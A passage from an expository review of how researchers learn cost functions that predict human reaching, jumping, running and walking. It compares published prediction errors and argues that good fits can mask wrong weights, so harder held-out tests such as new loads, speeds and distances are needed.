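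A later paper, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, found less need to combine costs. The fitted combination had an average error of 5.5 cm, which was not significantly different from the 6.2 cm error of a purely kinematic cost. The combination could hardly have had a larger error, because its weights can always be set to reproduce the kinematic cost.

### One cost for everyone

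Mehrdad and colleagues (2025) tested learned weights on held-out movements. They selected two people from the bar recordings and used minimal-observation IRL to fit separate weights for each posture to ten trials by one of them. On that person's other ten trials, the average joint-angle error was 10.9 degrees with constant weights, 7.7 with weights that varied across six sections of the movement, and 7.0 with eight sections. These errors were only slightly larger than on the training trials, so the benefit of time-varying weights was not just overfitting to particular trials.

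The benefit varied a lot between postures, however. From one posture, using six sections gave an error of 7.1 degrees in training and 14.7 on the held-out trials, where constant weights gave 15.9. From another, constant weights gave a held-out error of 3.0 degrees, and using eight sections only reduced this to 2.8. The fitting method may also partly explain why constant weights did badly overall. The Riemannian bilevel test used constant weights and came within about 4 degrees for most postures, though it fitted each recording separately.

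In 2026, Mehrdad and colleagues tested whether a single time-varying cost could predict the movements of 15 people in all five postures. The table gives the joint-angle error, averaged over the postures.

| Cost function | Recordings used for each fit | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One for each person and posture | 3 | 9.7° |
| One for each person | 5 | 12.5° |
| One for everybody | 75 | 12.5° |
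| Constant weights from Berret and colleagues | – | 15.7° |

Sharing a cost between people made almost no difference, which is good evidence that these 15 people reach in similar ways, but sharing it between postures added nearly 3 degrees to the error. This fits poorly with the theory, in which a cost should stay the same when the starting point changes. The weights for a single posture may have fitted better because they had to fit fewer movements, or the features may be missing something that depends on posture.

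The shared fit used data from every person and every posture, so the result does not show how well the cost would predict a new person or posture. Much of its advantage over the constant weights comes from one posture, where the error fell from 16.2 to 7.8 degrees. For the other four postures together, the error fell by about 12%.

The constant weights may be better than they look here. An error of 15 degrees at the shoulder alone would move the fingertip of a 70 cm arm by about 18 cm, far more than the errors Berret and colleagues reported. Some of the gap could be timing, which a comparison of paths ignores. Mehrdad and colleagues also ran the old weights in a different model of the arm, in which the planner sets the joint torques directly, whereas in the original model torque had to build up gradually, as it does in muscles.

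The two groups also disagree about whether energy or acceleration matters more. Direct measurements suggest that energy and acceleration may be less distinct than they seem. Wong, Cluff and Kuo (2021), in *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, measured the metabolic energy that ten people used while reaching with both arms, and found that jerkier movements used more. They attribute this to the energy needed to change muscle force quickly. The energy feature in the bar studies includes only mechanical work, so a large weight on acceleration could partly reflect the metabolic energy the feature omits.

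### Jumping and running

Westermann and colleagues recorded nearly 800 standing jumps by 22 people, to targets at 55%, 70% and 85% of each person's longest jump. They started with 40 features, dropped those that received no weight, and fitted time-varying weights to the remaining 17. They used a residual method, which does not produce a predicted jump to compare with the real one.

Westermann and colleagues instead compared the weights with a separate analysis of what makes people land on the target. The body's velocity at take-off and the placement of the feet were important in both. But this agreement is weak support for the weights, because the same analysis had guided the choice of features.

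Park and Levine learned a cost function for running, with 74 weights, from one run by one person. They compared it with a cost that simply tracked the recorded run in two new conditions, rough ground and a strong sideways push. The simulated runner coped with the rough ground under both costs. After the push, it took a side step with the learned cost, but slid sideways using very large torques with the tracking cost.

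Park and Levine judged these motions by eye, without a human recording for comparison. Recording a person's response to the push would hardly be possible, because it would give a 70 kg person a sideways speed of about 7 metres per second. The test shows that the cost can produce a plausible motion in a new situation, which is useful for a robot or an animated character, but it provides no evidence about what a person would do there.

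### Fits and weights can disagree

The true cost weights of a simulated walker are known, so researchers can check whether a learned cost that fits the motion well also has accurate weights. In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2019) simulated a planar walker with a torso, two thighs and two shanks. Its cost combined squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the squared rate of change of torque. They generated one step for each of four sets of weights, then tried to recover each set from its step.

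The method looks for weights under which the recorded step has a lower cost than every alternative found so far. It then plans a step with those weights, adds it to the alternatives and repeats, up to 25 times. It returns the weights whose planned step came closest to the recording. With a correct model and a clean recording, the average error in the weights was below 1%.

Rebula and colleagues then introduced one fault at a time:

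- noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each signal's range
- a model with 10% too much mass in each leg segment
- a required walking speed 10% too high
- three extra features, for torso angle, step length and foot height, that had played no part in the original step

Of the four faults, noise led to the worst match with the recorded motion but the smallest error in the weights. The planner could not reproduce the noise, but the underlying preferences were still recoverable. The extra features led to the largest error in the weights, although the planned steps matched the recordings about as closely as in one of the fault-free tests. In the worst case, the search passed close to the right weights and then settled on others because those produced a step slightly closer to the recording.

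A person's true cost weights are unknown, so an observer can judge learned weights only by how closely the motion they predict matches the person's actual motion. In these tests, that measure would have led an observer to trust wrong weights and doubt correct ones.

Rebula and colleagues also warn that a missing constraint can look like a preference. If someone crouches to walk under a low beam and the model leaves out the beam, the learned cost function may include a preference for crouching.

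### Why a wrong cost can fit

Almost any cost seems to predict movement well when the end point is fixed. Suppose a person turns a joint by 60 degrees along a minimum-jerk curve. A cost on squared velocity alone predicts that the joint will jump to a constant speed and then stop instantly, which no human joint does. But if the planner is given the start, the end and the duration, the root-mean-square error of this prediction is only 6.2 degrees, similar to the errors of the best time-varying costs in the 2025 study. Those costs also had to predict where on the bar the finger would land, which is a harder task. Even so, a learned cost should be required to predict movement better than a simple curve that uses the same information.

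A model with flexible weights can fit too many different movements. In the four-move example with w = 1, if the effort weight can change at every move, any four forward moves that stop short of the goal are optimal for some weights. Moves of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 are optimal for weights of 2, 0.5, 1 and 2. The fit is perfect but gives no information about the person. The 2026 reaching study used seven weights for every two samples, which contain only four joint angles. Averaging over many people and postures limits this freedom, but a separate fit to three recordings is much less constrained. Berret and colleagues themselves note that a theory that allows any combination of costs "could be unfalsifiable".

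A short prediction horizon also makes errors in a learned cost harder to detect. In a smooth reach of one radian in 1.2 seconds, assuming that the joint will keep its current velocity for the next tenth of a second gives an error of little more than 1 degree, without any theory of what people minimise. If a robot replans from the latest measurement many times a second, its next-step predictions will therefore be accurate under many costs, and predicting the whole movement from its start is a much stricter test.

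### Walking at new speeds, slopes and loads

The broadest test on new conditions used weights tuned by hand instead of learned. In *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations*, Afschrift, Kistemaker and colleagues (2025) used a simulated body with 92 muscles. Its cost is a weighted sum of features such as squared metabolic power, muscle activation and joint acceleration. Earlier work had chosen the weights to make walking at 1.3 metres per second look realistic. Afschrift and colleagues kept them unchanged and compared the simulation with nine published experiments.

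The simulation captured how people's joint motion changes with speed from 0.7 to 1.6 metres per second. At 1.8 metres per second and above it switched to running, while the people in one of the experiments had to keep walking up to 2 metres per second. The table compares the predicted and measured changes from ordinary level walking.

| What changed | Predicted change in stride frequency | Predicted change in metabolic power |
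|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10% too large | 10% too small |
| Added load | 30% too small | 21% too small |
| Slope | 90% too small | 27% too small |

The cost also failed to predict when people would rather walk crouched on level ground than upright up a slope. In one experiment, people preferred crouching once the gradient exceeded about 12 to 18%, but in the simulation crouching had the lower cost at every gradient tested, starting from 6%.

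Some of these errors may come from the simulated body rather than the cost. The simulated muscles could convert up to 58% of their energy into mechanical work, on average, compared with 20 to 30% in laboratory measurements. When Afschrift and colleagues put a more realistic energy model into the cost, the predicted energy use at different speeds became accurate, but the walking became less realistic. The original weights may have been compensating for errors in the simulated body. Learned weights can also compensate for such errors, but the compensation will fail when the conditions change.

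Afschrift and colleagues also doubt that recordings at one speed contain enough information to identify the cost. They recommend fitting it to many conditions at once, chosen so that the features favour different motions.

### If a robot only needs predictions

Engineers may not need the true cost function. Rebula and colleagues point out that a robot does not have human muscles, so a cost that described them exactly would be of little use to it. They suggest that a more abstract cost may transfer better to machines. A robot that works beside people also needs only enough accuracy for its task. An error of 8 cm in predicting where a hand will land may be fine for keeping out of the way, but not for putting a cup into the hand.

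This is a good reason to stop arguing about what the brain represents, but not to accept a good fit as evidence, because a robot is given a cost for use in situations where there are no recordings. The extra features in the walking test did no visible harm on level ground, but on stairs a weight on step length or foot height could easily produce the wrong step. Rebula and colleagues propose testing whether a cost learned from someone's level walking predicts how the same person climbs stairs.

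### Which movements to hold out

Testing a learned cost on held-out repeats of the same movement shows only whether it was overfitted to particular trials. A new distance or goal is a stronger test. For example, the 2010 walking-path cost was fitted to short walks, and it predicts a running speed for a 50 m walk. *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* (2023) uses a cost of energy plus time and compares its predictions with people's speeds over different distances. This cost predicts a changing speed on short walks and a steady speed on long ones, although it has no term that rewards steady speed.

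Predicting movement at new speeds tests whether a learned cost captures how the whole movement adapts. *Muscle Synergies Facilitate Computational Prediction of Subject-Specific Walking Motions* (2016) fitted a model to one person's walking at 0.5 metres per second, then used it to predict their walking at 0.8 and 1.1 metres per second, including the duration of each stride.

New loads can separate costs that no change of distance can. Suppose a person turns a joint horizontally, without friction, through an angle d from rest to rest. They trade the duration T against squared acceleration with weight a, so the cost is

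T + 12ad²/T³

The best duration is then proportional to √d. If the cost penalizes squared torque instead of squared acceleration, the effort term is also multiplied by the square of the joint's inertia I, and the best duration is proportional to √(Id). With the usual load, the weights can be chosen so that both costs predict the same duration at every distance. If a held object doubles the inertia, the torque cost predicts that the reach takes 41% longer, while the acceleration cost predicts no change. This difference would not appear if the duration were prescribed, because both costs would then give the same trajectory.

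Researchers can also measure effort instead of inferring it from the motion. *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* (2024) measured the energy eight people used when making 10 cm reaches at six speeds with each of four loads, up to 9.1 kg.

A cost can predict movements it was not fitted to. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (2025) measured the energy people used while walking in circles of different sizes at set speeds, then calculated the paths that would use the least energy in other tasks. The results explained why people slow down for turns, how they go round obstacles and through doorways, and why they sometimes take a longer path when a shorter one would use more energy.
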